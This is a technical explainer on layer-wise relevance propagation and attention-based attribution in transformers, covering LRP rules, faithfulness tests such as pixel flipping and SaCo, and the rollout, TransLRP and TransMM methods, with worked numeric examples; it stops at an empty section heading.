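# Relevance propagation through attention in transformers, and what reweighting tokens does to it

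## Background on attention and layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining one output of a neural network. The methods start from that output, for example the score for the class "cat", and pass it backward through the layers. At each layer they divide it among the neurons that contributed to it, until every part of the input has a share. These shares, one per word or image region, are called an attribution and measure how much each part contributed to the output. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers around 2015 and later applied it to transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image models.

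Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation that splits up a single prediction on a single input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes it from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

### Contribution and sensitivity

The simplest tool for studying a network's output is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one nudges an input. This is sensitivity, and it can differ sharply from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments:

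C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into x₂. Suppose the investor has already placed $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. The gradient ranks x₂ first, while the dollar contributions rank x₁ first. Both rankings are correct, but only the ranking by contribution shows where the predicted capital came from. Each contribution is the gradient multiplied by the actual input, a method called gradient times input.

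In a linear model, gradient times input gives each input's exact contribution to the output. In a nonlinear network, the gradient can be zero even when an input has affected the output. For example, let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, yet at x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Gradient-based scores can also mislead in trained networks. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Scores proportional to the squared gradient put a considerable amount of relevance on the empty border of the image.

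No method can, in general, capture both sensitivity and contribution with one score per input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves this for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. In the proof, the scores must stay constant within each linear piece, as a gradient does, and it must be possible to recover the output from the scores and the input. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and one constant, so D scores cannot hold all of it. Anyone who computes an attribution therefore has to choose between sensitivity and contribution, and relevance propagation measures contribution.

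### How a transformer computes an output

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Both models turn each token into a vector and update these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

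The attention part multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair, and the scores decide how much of each value vector goes where. In the notation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole step is

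Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T/√d) V

Here d is the length of a query or key vector, and the division by √d offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with that length. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by the row's total, so that every row holds positive weights that sum to one. The resulting table of weights is the attention matrix A. For one token the formula becomes

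y_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Row i belongs to the receiving token, and column j to the source token whose value vector v_j enters the sum. Each row adds up to one, while a column can add up to anything between zero and the number of tokens, depending on how much the tokens attend to that source. The order of the indices varies in the literature. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), for instance, uses p_ij with i as the source and j as the receiver, so readers comparing formulas have to swap them.

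Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A model with six layers and eight heads per layer has 48 attention matrices for a single input, and any method that uses them to score tokens has to reduce them to one number per token.

A residual connection around both the attention part and the feed-forward network adds each module's input to its output. *Machine Learning* (2025) compares its role to that of the gated units in older recurrent networks, which kept the training signal from fading. This matters for attribution because a token's own content passes upward whatever the attention weights are. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, write the combined step as (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, so each token receives the attention mix plus a full copy of itself. Transformers also contain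 LayerNorm, which centres each vector and rescales it to a standard size.

After the last transformer layer, the model turns many vectors into one answer. Many classifiers add to the input a classification (CLS) token that represents no word or image patch, and compute the answer from its final vector. Models that predict the next word use the final vector at the last position. In both cases, a linear step then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a softmax can turn these logits into probabilities.

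Attributions usually explain the logit rather than the probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why, using a network that adds two inputs and applies a sigmoid function, which squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output rises from 0.5 to about 1, and x₁ gets credit for the increase of 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the output is still about 1, so the two inputs share the same 0.5 and the contribution of x₁ drops to 0.25, although x₁ has not changed. Its contribution to the sum before the sigmoid is 100 in both cases.

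### Why attention weights alone are a poor attribution

In the formula for y_i, source token j contributes A_ij v_j to the receiving token, so its effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. The CLS token's row of attention weights is therefore an incomplete explanation of the output. Suppose that three source tokens have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that their value vectors have components 0.1, −2 and 1 along the direction that raises the logit. Their contributions are then 0.07, −0.4 and 0.1. The token with the largest weight has the smallest effect, and the token with the second-largest weight lowers the logit. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show which tokens count against the output.

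The attention weights also leave out the feed-forward networks, which transform every vector between attention steps. Above the first layer, the weights no longer refer to individual input tokens. The vector at position j in layer 4 is a mixture of many tokens, so we can infer little about the input token at position j from a large weight on column j in that layer.

To measure how much this matters, Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by the CLS token's attention weights, averaged over heads. The rank correlation, where 1 means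 identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.69 in the first layer. In the five layers above, the average was between −0.11 and 0.29, with a spread of 0.39 to 0.52, so the match varied widely between sentences. This is a small model on one grammatical task, and removing words one at a time is an imperfect measure, but the drop after the first layer is consistent with mixing being the cause. They also looked at a larger pretrained model on movie-review sentiment, where attention weights correlated with gradients at only about 0.1 in every layer they report. This is weaker evidence because gradients measure sensitivity.

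Another objection is that the weights are not unique. If two source tokens have the same value vector, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the head's output unchanged. Sarpong and Commey review studies of trained models that found quite different attention weights giving identical or nearly identical predictions. They also report a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who treat attention as one plausible explanation without claiming that it is the only one. The reply has some force, because the actual weights may have helped produce an answer even if other weights could have produced it too. But the existence of these alternatives does mean that a pattern of weights alone is poor evidence for why the model gave one answer and not another.

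### The basic rule and its variants

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They assign the output neuron a relevance equal to the output f(x) and require the total to stay the same on the way down:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = Σ_i R_i (layer below) = … = Σ (relevance of the inputs)

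This is conservation. Applied to a transformer, it would mean that the scores of all the tokens add up to the logit.

Conservation alone does not make an attribution meaningful. As Montavon and colleagues point out, one could spread f(x) evenly over all pixels, or hand the whole of it to the first pixel, and the sum would be right both times. What gives LRP its content is the rule for dividing relevance, which follows the contributions in the forward computation. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i, w_ij the weight on its connection to neuron j in the layer above, and z_ij = a_i w_ij its contribution to that neuron. The basic rule is

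R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Each neuron j hands its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed, and each neuron i adds up what it receives. (The index i stands for the lower layer here, the opposite of its place in the attention matrix.)

A linear neuron with inputs 3, 2 and 1 and weights 2, −1 and 1 receives contributions of 6, −2 and 1, which sum to its value of 5. If it is the output neuron, its relevance is also 5, and the inputs receive 5·6/5 = 6, 5·(−2)/5 = −2 and 5·1/5 = 1. If it is in the middle of a network and has received a relevance of 10 from the layer above, these shares double to 12, −4 and 2. The second input gets negative relevance in both cases because it lowered the neuron's value.

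The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions 6 and −5.9 has the value 0.1, and if its relevance is 1, its inputs receive 60 and −59. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε of the same sign to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 30 and −29.5. These sum to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

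Biases, the constants that a neuron adds to its inputs, absorb relevance too. With a bias of 3, the neuron with contributions 6, −2 and 1 has a value and relevance of 8. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs again receive 6, −2 and 1, and the remaining 3 stays with the bias. If the denominator excludes the bias, the inputs receive 9.6, −3.2 and 1.6, which conserves the total by crediting the inputs with the bias's contribution of 3.

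Another group of rules favours positive contributions. The γ rule adds γ times the positive part of each weight before computing the shares, so supporting inputs count for more and cancellation is less of a problem. As γ grows, the rule approaches the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions. Bach and colleagues had already proposed the related αβ rule, which divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by α and β. In their version α + β = 1; newer work such as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of β and requires α − β = 1. The table applies these rules to the neuron without a bias, with a relevance of 5.

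| Rule | Input 1 (contributes 6) | Input 2 (contributes −2) | Input 3 (contributes 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 5 | −1.67 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| γ = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 5 |
| z⁺ | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 8.57 | −5 | 1.43 | 5 |

Four of the five rows conserve relevance, yet their results for the second input range from no effect to a strong negative one. Bach and colleagues allowed for such differences by defining LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they left the choice among those algorithms to other considerations.

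Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition gave a reason for choosing the z⁺ rule. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and compares the actual inputs with a nearby reference point where that function is zero. The relevance of an input is then its weight times its distance from the reference. When activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, shrinking only the inputs with positive weights gives such a point. In the example, the positive contributions sum to 7 and the negative one is −2, so shrinking the first and third inputs by five sevenths reduces the positive sum to 2 and brings the neuron to zero. Only those two inputs change, so they receive all the relevance, 4.29 and 0.71, as under the z⁺ rule.

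For one-layer networks with zero or negative biases, the derivation guarantees that scores are conservative and never negative. For deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues needed a further approximation. Requiring non-negative scores also assumes that nothing in the input counts as evidence against the output. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, however, removing inputs with negative scores raised the output. The z⁺ rule gives less noisy heatmaps but hides such evidence.

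### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

The basic rule uses no derivatives, and Bach and colleagues presented it as something different from gradient methods. For one important class of networks the two coincide. Suppose that every neuron computes a_j = ReLU(z_j), where z_j is the plain sum of its contributions, with no bias. Dividing the basic rule by a_i gives

R_i / a_i = Σ_j w_ij (R_j / z_j)

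For an active neuron the ReLU changes nothing, so z_j = a_j, and the term in brackets becomes R_j / a_j. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero, contributes nothing to the layer above and therefore holds no relevance, so it drops out. The ratio R/a thus passes from layer to layer by multiplication with the weights of the active neurons. The chain rule of calculus prescribes the same recursion for the gradient. Both start at the output with the value 1, since the output's relevance equals its activation, and so they agree everywhere:

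R_i = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i

We can check this by hand on a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 4 and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) = 1, and the output is f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 10. The hidden neurons receive relevances of 12 and −2. Each input gets 6 from h₁, because each contributed 2 of its 4. The inputs contributed −1 and 2 to h₂, so they get 2 and −4 from it. The totals are 8 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum to 10. The gradient of f is 8 with respect to x₁ and 1 with respect to x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives the same 8 and 2.

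Shrikumar and colleagues derived this equivalence for piecewise linear networks and noted that it still holds with biases if the denominators include them. Ancona and colleagues generalised it by showing that the ε rule, when ε is negligible, always equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. This ratio equals the slope for a ReLU but not for a sigmoid, where it can become very large when the input is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the method stopped giving meaningful scores in that case.

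Srinivas and Fleuret explain why the scores sum to the output. Doubling the input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output, and for any function that scales in this way, the gradients times the inputs add up to the function's value. If the network has biases, the output equals this sum plus the sum of each bias times the gradient with respect to it. Sarpong and Commey state in their survey that gradient times input adds up to the output only for linear models. That claim is too narrow, because the same is true of bias-free ReLU networks, which are not linear.

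Ali and colleagues identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the places in a transformer where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance, because their outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs. An attention head multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input. For a product of two such quantities, u·v, gradient times input credits u·v to each factor, so the total relevance is twice the output. LayerNorm divides by the size of its own input, so doubling the input leaves the result almost unchanged, and gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance. LRP methods for transformers differ mainly in the rules they use instead of the gradient at these two operations.

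## How an attribution is tested

A heatmap can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A heatmap centred on the dog would satisfy most viewers, although the model ignores the dog. An accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and look like a mistake. There is no known correct attribution to compare either heatmap with, because people want attributions when they cannot follow the model's computation directly.

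Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model relies on. Researchers test it by removing part of the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. If the scores are faithful, removing a token with a high score should lower the output a lot, and removing one with a score near zero should change little. Removing a token usually means replacing it with something meant to carry no information, such as a patch in the image's average colour or a special mask word.

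### Leave-one-out

The simplest experiment removes one token at a time. If x∖i is the input without token i, its leave-one-out score is

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x∖i)

A leave-one-out score measures how much the model's output changes when one token is removed or replaced. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word with a placeholder. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats these scores as the reference that LRP should approximate. The scores depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps get the same scores. In a linear model with zero as the replacement, each score equals the input's exact contribution. The drawback is that every token needs its own run of the model.

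Leave-one-out is a weaker reference when inputs interact. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, You and colleagues point out that removing any one input reduces the output from 24 to 0. Each input scores 24, and the scores sum to 72, three times the output. Redundant inputs cause the opposite problem. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) study a function that adds 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present and 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. With all four present the output is 1, but removing any one of them changes nothing, so all four scores are zero. An attribution can therefore disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong, and most tests remove several tokens at once.

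### Three measures that remove several tokens

Pixel flipping goes back to Bach and colleagues' original LRP paper. The tester sorts the tokens by score, removes them one after another from the highest down, and records the output f_k after k removals. With d tokens, the result is the area under this curve:

AUC = (1/d) Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (f_k + f_{k+1})/2

A lower area is better because it means the output fell early. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops f(x) − f_k, so higher is better. Another, insertion, starts from an empty input and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, which should bring the output back quickly.

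Faithfulness Correlation comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). The tester draws many random subsets S of a fixed size, removes each from the original input, and compares the drop in output with the sum of the subset's scores s_i:

FC = corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} s_i , f(x) − f(x∖S) )

Here corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the drops rise in a straight line with the summed scores.

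Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, introduced the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). They sort the pixels or patches by score and cut the list into K groups of equal size, G₁ to G_K. They then remove each group separately, with everything else in place, and record the drop Δ_i in the probability of the predicted class. Every pair of groups is a small test: the group with the higher total score s(G) should cause at least as large a drop. A pair that passes adds the difference between its two totals, and a pair that fails subtracts it:

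SaCo = Σ_{i<j} c_ij (s(G_i) − s(G_j)) / Σ_{i<j} (s(G_i) − s(G_j))

where c_ij is 1 if Δ_i ≥ Δ_j and −1 otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1. A failure costs more when the attribution put the two groups far apart.

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) applies all three measures to whole patches. It replaces removed patches with the image's mean value and uses random subsets of 20 patches for Faithfulness Correlation.

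### Order and size

Pixel flipping uses the scores only to sort the tokens, while Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo also use the sizes of the scores. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model's output is 10, that removing tokens A, B, C and D lowers it by 5, 2, 3 and 0, and that removing several tokens lowers it by the sum of their effects. The table compares four attributions, using all six pairs of tokens as the subsets for Faithfulness Correlation and single tokens as the groups for SaCo.

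| Scores for A, B, C, D | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 9, 5, 4, 0 | 3.25 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 8, 7, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 9, 4, 5, 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rows rank the tokens in the same order, A, B, C, D, so in each the output falls from 10 to 5, 3, 0 and 0, and the area is 3.25. All three wrongly place B above C, although C matters more. Both size-dependent measures rise in the second row, where the gap between B and C is small relative to the other gaps, and fall in the third, where that gap is wider. Pixel flipping improves only in the last row, where B and C change places.

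Methods that reweight tokens use gates, numbers that each multiply one source token's share during propagation. A gate can stretch or compress the scores without changing their order, so Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo can improve even when the ranking of tokens does not. Šula reports larger gains on these two measures than on pixel flipping for gates computed from gradients. That result would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a real improvement in the sizes of the scores, so one has to check how much the ranking changed.

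None of the three measures tests conservation. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies their sum by ten, but leaves the order, the correlation and the SaCo ratio unchanged. A measure called infidelity does detect this rescaling. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for a perturbation and the change that actually occurs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe it alongside seven other measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

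### Problems with removing tokens in sequence

Pixel flipping removes the least important tokens last. By then the output may be too low to fall much further, so the curve gives little information about them. Wu and colleagues show this on a photograph of a linnet, using one random heatmap and two from real methods. With all three, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, and all three got a high AOPC. Across three image datasets, random scores did about as well on the cumulative measures as established methods, and better than some. Reversing the removal order also changed how methods ranked. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image, ranked best on three measures that remove important pixels first, but worst on the one that starts with unimportant pixels.

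SaCo avoids this problem and gives random scores a value near zero, as it should. But its values depend on the number of groups. In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results, TransMM, which combines attention weights with their gradients, scored 0.60 with five groups, 0.46 with ten and 0.37 with twenty. Another attention-based method, ATTCAT, scored 0.32, 0.36 and 0.36, so TransMM's clear lead almost disappears as the groups get smaller. Like leave-one-out, SaCo can also miss redundant evidence because it removes groups separately. If two groups each contain enough to identify the object, removing either one may have no effect.

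Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) note in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that a single ranking can select the best set of every size only if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. This condition can fail when tokens interact, since the most useful single token may not belong to the most useful pair.

### The choice of replacement

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test, another name for pixel flipping, with 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, average values, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the replacement used, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

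They also proved that the problem exists for linear models. Gradient times input gives the best possible order when the tester replaces the chosen inputs with zero, but the plain gradient does when the tester adds random noise to them instead. In the investment model from the previous section, setting x₁ to zero lowers the predicted capital far more than setting x₂ to zero, but adding a random amount of up to a dollar to each investment changes the prediction nearly ten times as much through x₂ as through x₁. The first test measures contribution and the second measures sensitivity, so the choice of replacement determines which kind of method scores best.

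A good replacement should remove information without producing an image unlike anything in the training data. None of the standard replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Insertion is affected most because it starts from a fully blanked image. On average, about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, while most of deletion's score came from more normal images. Filling the gap with a realistic generated background does not solve the problem either. In the husky example, the generator would replace snow with more snow and leave the evidence in place.

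For language models, Edin and colleagues replace tokens with the mask token that many models were trained with. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use its end-of-text token instead. Such differences make published results hard to combine. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicting findings partly to inconsistent replacement values and masking thresholds.

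### When the altered input takes another route

Even when the output responds as expected, the model may be computing it differently from before. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested this by searching for heatmaps that maximise the insertion score. On ImageNet with ResNet50, their heatmaps reached 0.849, against 0.566 for the best existing method in the comparison. They then identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the original image, by switching off channels until its probability had halved, and repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimised heatmaps kept about 80% of their score on two convolutional networks, while ordinary methods kept 36% to 46%. Much of the high score therefore came from channels that had mattered little to the original prediction.

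The same search could also start from a black image and make the model predict a requested class, which it did 99.5% of the time on the vision transformer DeiT-Small. But the evidence for rerouting is less complete for this model. When Zhang and McMillan masked important patches instead of channels, the optimised heatmaps kept 45% of their score, and those from AttnLRP, an LRP variant for transformers, kept 47%. These experiments show that someone can exploit the insertion test, but not that ordinary attributions do. Møller and colleagues also train a network to maximise the insertion area. Its heatmaps did well on several other tests, but those tests do not check which internal channels carry the output.

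Replacing a token changes its key, and since each row of attention weights sums to one, the weights on all the other tokens change too. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, therefore distinguish two versions of a removal test. One lets the model recompute its attention weights after the removal. The other keeps the weights from the original input, so the output changes mainly because the content of the removed tokens is gone. This second version should better match an attribution method that treats attention weights as constants.

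### When scores are not comparable

The result of a removal test also depends on the model. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Gradient times input is exactly right for both, but its AOPC is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second model relies on fewer inputs. In trained language models, the highest achievable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the former and poor for the latter. Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest scores that any ordering can achieve. They find these limits by exhaustive search for short texts and approximate them for long ones. Comparing a gated and an ungated attribution on the same model and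 inputs avoids the problem.

In soft removal, the tester keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much of the original prediction remains. This creates a different bias in favor of methods with larger average scores, since they keep more of the text. Huang and Chan found this on film reviews with a Llama model, where random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, while DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, kept 20 and got 0.087. A gate that raises many scores could look like an improvement for the same reason.

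The correction raises all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average of the nine methods on both language models tested. On the companion measure, which removes high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still did better than at least two real methods on each model. Equalising the number of words removes one bias, but it does not make the test reliable for every method.

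The measures often disagree. Wu and colleagues computed rank correlations between the results of different measures on individual images. The average correlation among four common measures, all of which remove pixels cumulatively, was 0.48. Between SaCo and each of those four, it was only 0.18 to 0.22. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures an aspect of faithfulness that the others miss. The low correlations are consistent with that, but noise in any of the measures would also lower them. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight image models, Faithfulness Correlation did little to separate good methods from bad ones. The choice between LRP variants also depends on the measure, since You and colleagues found that the variant closer to leave-one-out does worse on insertion and deletion.

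Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement alone cannot remove such conflicts, because an attribution has no fixed meaning. It can be read as a forecast of how far the output will fall, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few important inputs, and the same scores can be accurate under one reading and wrong under another. Someone looking for the ten most important patches needs only the order near the top. LRP divides the output into shares, so its scores also represent the size of each input's contribution, which pixel flipping cannot check.

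## Combining attention matrices across layers

Above the first layer, attention weights apply to mixtures of input tokens, so using them to score the input requires tracing those mixtures back to the original tokens. Attention rollout, TransLRP and TransMM do this by multiplying together one matrix from each layer. Rollout builds its matrices from attention weights alone, while TransLRP and TransMM also use the gradient of the output being explained.

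### Attention rollout

Rollout comes from the same paper in which Abnar and Zuidema measured how poorly raw attention weights match the effect of removing words. Its only inputs are the attention matrices from one run of the model. For each layer l, it averages the matrices over the heads to get A_l, adds the identity matrix I for the residual connection, and halves the result so that each row again sums to one:

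Ã_l = (A_l + I)/2

It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

rollout = Ã_L · … · Ã_2 · Ã_1

Row i of the product estimates how much of each input token ended up in the final vector at position i. In a classifier that computes its answer from the CLS token, the CLS row is the attribution.

For two layers, the product is (A₂A₁ + A₂ + A₁ + I)/4, and each term stands for a set of routes. An image patch can reach CLS in layer 1 and stay there (A₁), stay in place in layer 1 and reach CLS in layer 2 (A₂), or move in both layers (A₂A₁). The identity term (I) covers tokens that never move. Rollout weights each route by the product of the weights of its steps and adds up all the routes between two positions.

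On the sentences with a missing verb, rollout through all six layers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of removing words, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. The first layer's correlation was almost as high, at 0.69, without combining any layers. On the pretrained movie-review model, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13, over 100 samples.

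Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as capacities and computes the maximum flow between CLS and each input token. A route can then carry as much as its smallest weight allows, instead of the product of all its weights. Flow reached a correlation of 0.70 by the third layer, where rollout was at 0.51, and the two were level at the top layer. The computation flow requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by sixteen. Most later work compares against rollout for that reason.

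Rollout inherits the weaknesses of attention weights and gives the same map for every class. In one test sentence, the singular subject was "article", and the plural noun "systems" stood closer to the missing verb. The model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout gave both nouns high scores and could not show that "systems" was evidence for a plural verb.

### TransLRP

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replaced the attention weights with quantities that depend on the chosen class. Their method, TransLRP, makes two backward passes. One computes ∇A, the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight. The other, an LRP pass, starts with a relevance of 1 on the class and computes R, the relevance of every attention weight. In layers with learned weights, the LRP pass counts only positive contributions, as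 the z⁺ rule does.

Two operations need a correction in the LRP pass. Multiplying two matrices that both depend on the input counts the result's relevance twice, and adding two vectors at a residual connection can produce huge relevance shares that cancel. Suppose a residual connection adds 100 and −99, and the sum has a relevance of 1. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 100 and −99. TransLRP instead divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute value of each term's total, which gives 100/199 ≈ 0.503 and 99/199 ≈ 0.497. These shares are small and still sum to 1, but the −99 term, which lowered the sum, now has positive relevance.

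The matrix for each layer is

I + E_h[(∇A ⊙ R)⁺]

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, ⁺ replaces negative entries with zero, and E_h averages over the heads. TransLRP multiplies these matrices in the same order as rollout and reads off the CLS row. For an image it drops the CLS token's score for itself, arranges the patch scores in a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

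The gradient makes the map specific to a class, because the same attention weight can raise the score for "cat" and lower the score for "dog". Taking the positive part before averaging the heads keeps opposing evidence from cancelling supporting evidence. If a pair of tokens has the values 0.4 in one head and −0.4 in another, the average is 0.2 instead of zero. But this also makes a patch that counts against the class look much like one that the model ignores. The identity represents the residual path, as in rollout. Without it, a token would keep only as much of its own content as it gets by attending to itself.

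### TransMM

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then dropped the LRP pass. Their simpler method, TransMM, uses the attention weights themselves in place of R:

M = E_h[(∇A ⊙ A)⁺]

A running matrix R, which now collects the result and no longer denotes LRP relevance, starts as the identity. From the first layer to the last, the update is

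R ← R + M·R

This is equivalent to multiplying R by I + M on the left, so TransMM chains its layers the same way TransLRP does. The scores again come from the CLS row. TransMM needs only ordinary backpropagation, whereas TransLRP needs an LRP rule for every layer of the network.

Multiplying A by its gradient takes the value vectors into account, because the gradient with respect to A_ij is the component of v_j along the direction that raises the class score. In the earlier example with three source tokens, the products equal the tokens' contributions, which are 0.07, −0.4 and 0.1. Taking the positive part gives M the entries 0.07, 0 and 0.1.

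A model with a CLS token, two patches and two layers shows how the update works. Suppose that the first layer gives this matrix M₁:

| Receiving token | CLS | Patch one | Patch two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Patch one | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Patch two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the first update, R is I + M₁, with the rows [1, 0.2, 0.1], [0, 1.1, 0.3] and [0, 0.1, 1.1]. In the second layer only the CLS row of M₂ matters for the result. Let it be [0, 0.4, 0.2]. The CLS row of R becomes

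[1, 0.2, 0.1] + 0.4·[0, 1.1, 0.3] + 0.2·[0, 0.1, 1.1] = [1, 0.66, 0.44]

Patch one scores 0.66 and patch two scores 0.44. Of patch two's score, 0.3 comes from CLS attending to it directly, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. Another 0.12 comes through patch one, which attended to patch two in the first layer, and the remaining 0.02 comes through patch two's attention to itself.

### Why the scores do not add up to the output

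TransMM is not LRP in the strict sense, because it never divides a fixed amount of relevance among inputs. The patch scores in the example sum to 1.10 regardless of the logit. Since M has no negative entries, each additional layer can only raise the scores or leave them unchanged. TransLRP conserves relevance during its LRP pass, but then it multiplies by gradients, discards negative entries and adds identities, so its final scores don't conserve relevance either.

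The products also have no clear meaning as contributions. Each entry of M₁ already measures an effect on the final class score, because it uses the gradient of that score. When TransMM multiplies an entry of M₁ by an entry of M₂, it combines two effects on the same output and counts the second layer's influence twice. In LRP, each step passes down a fraction of the relevance that the layer above received, so the product of these fractions is a fraction of the output.

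Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 4 leaves its predicted class unchanged and would multiply every LRP score by 4. In TransMM, it multiplies the contribution of routes with one attention step by 4 and that of routes with two steps by 16. Patch one had 0.6 from one-step routes and 0.06 from two-step routes, so its score rises from 0.66 to 2.4 + 0.96 = 3.36. Patch two had 0.3 and 0.14, so its score rises from 0.44 to 1.2 + 2.24 = 3.44. Patch two now ranks above patch one, even though only the scale of the logits changed. TransLRP has the same weakness because its matrices also contain one gradient factor per layer.

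### The original tests

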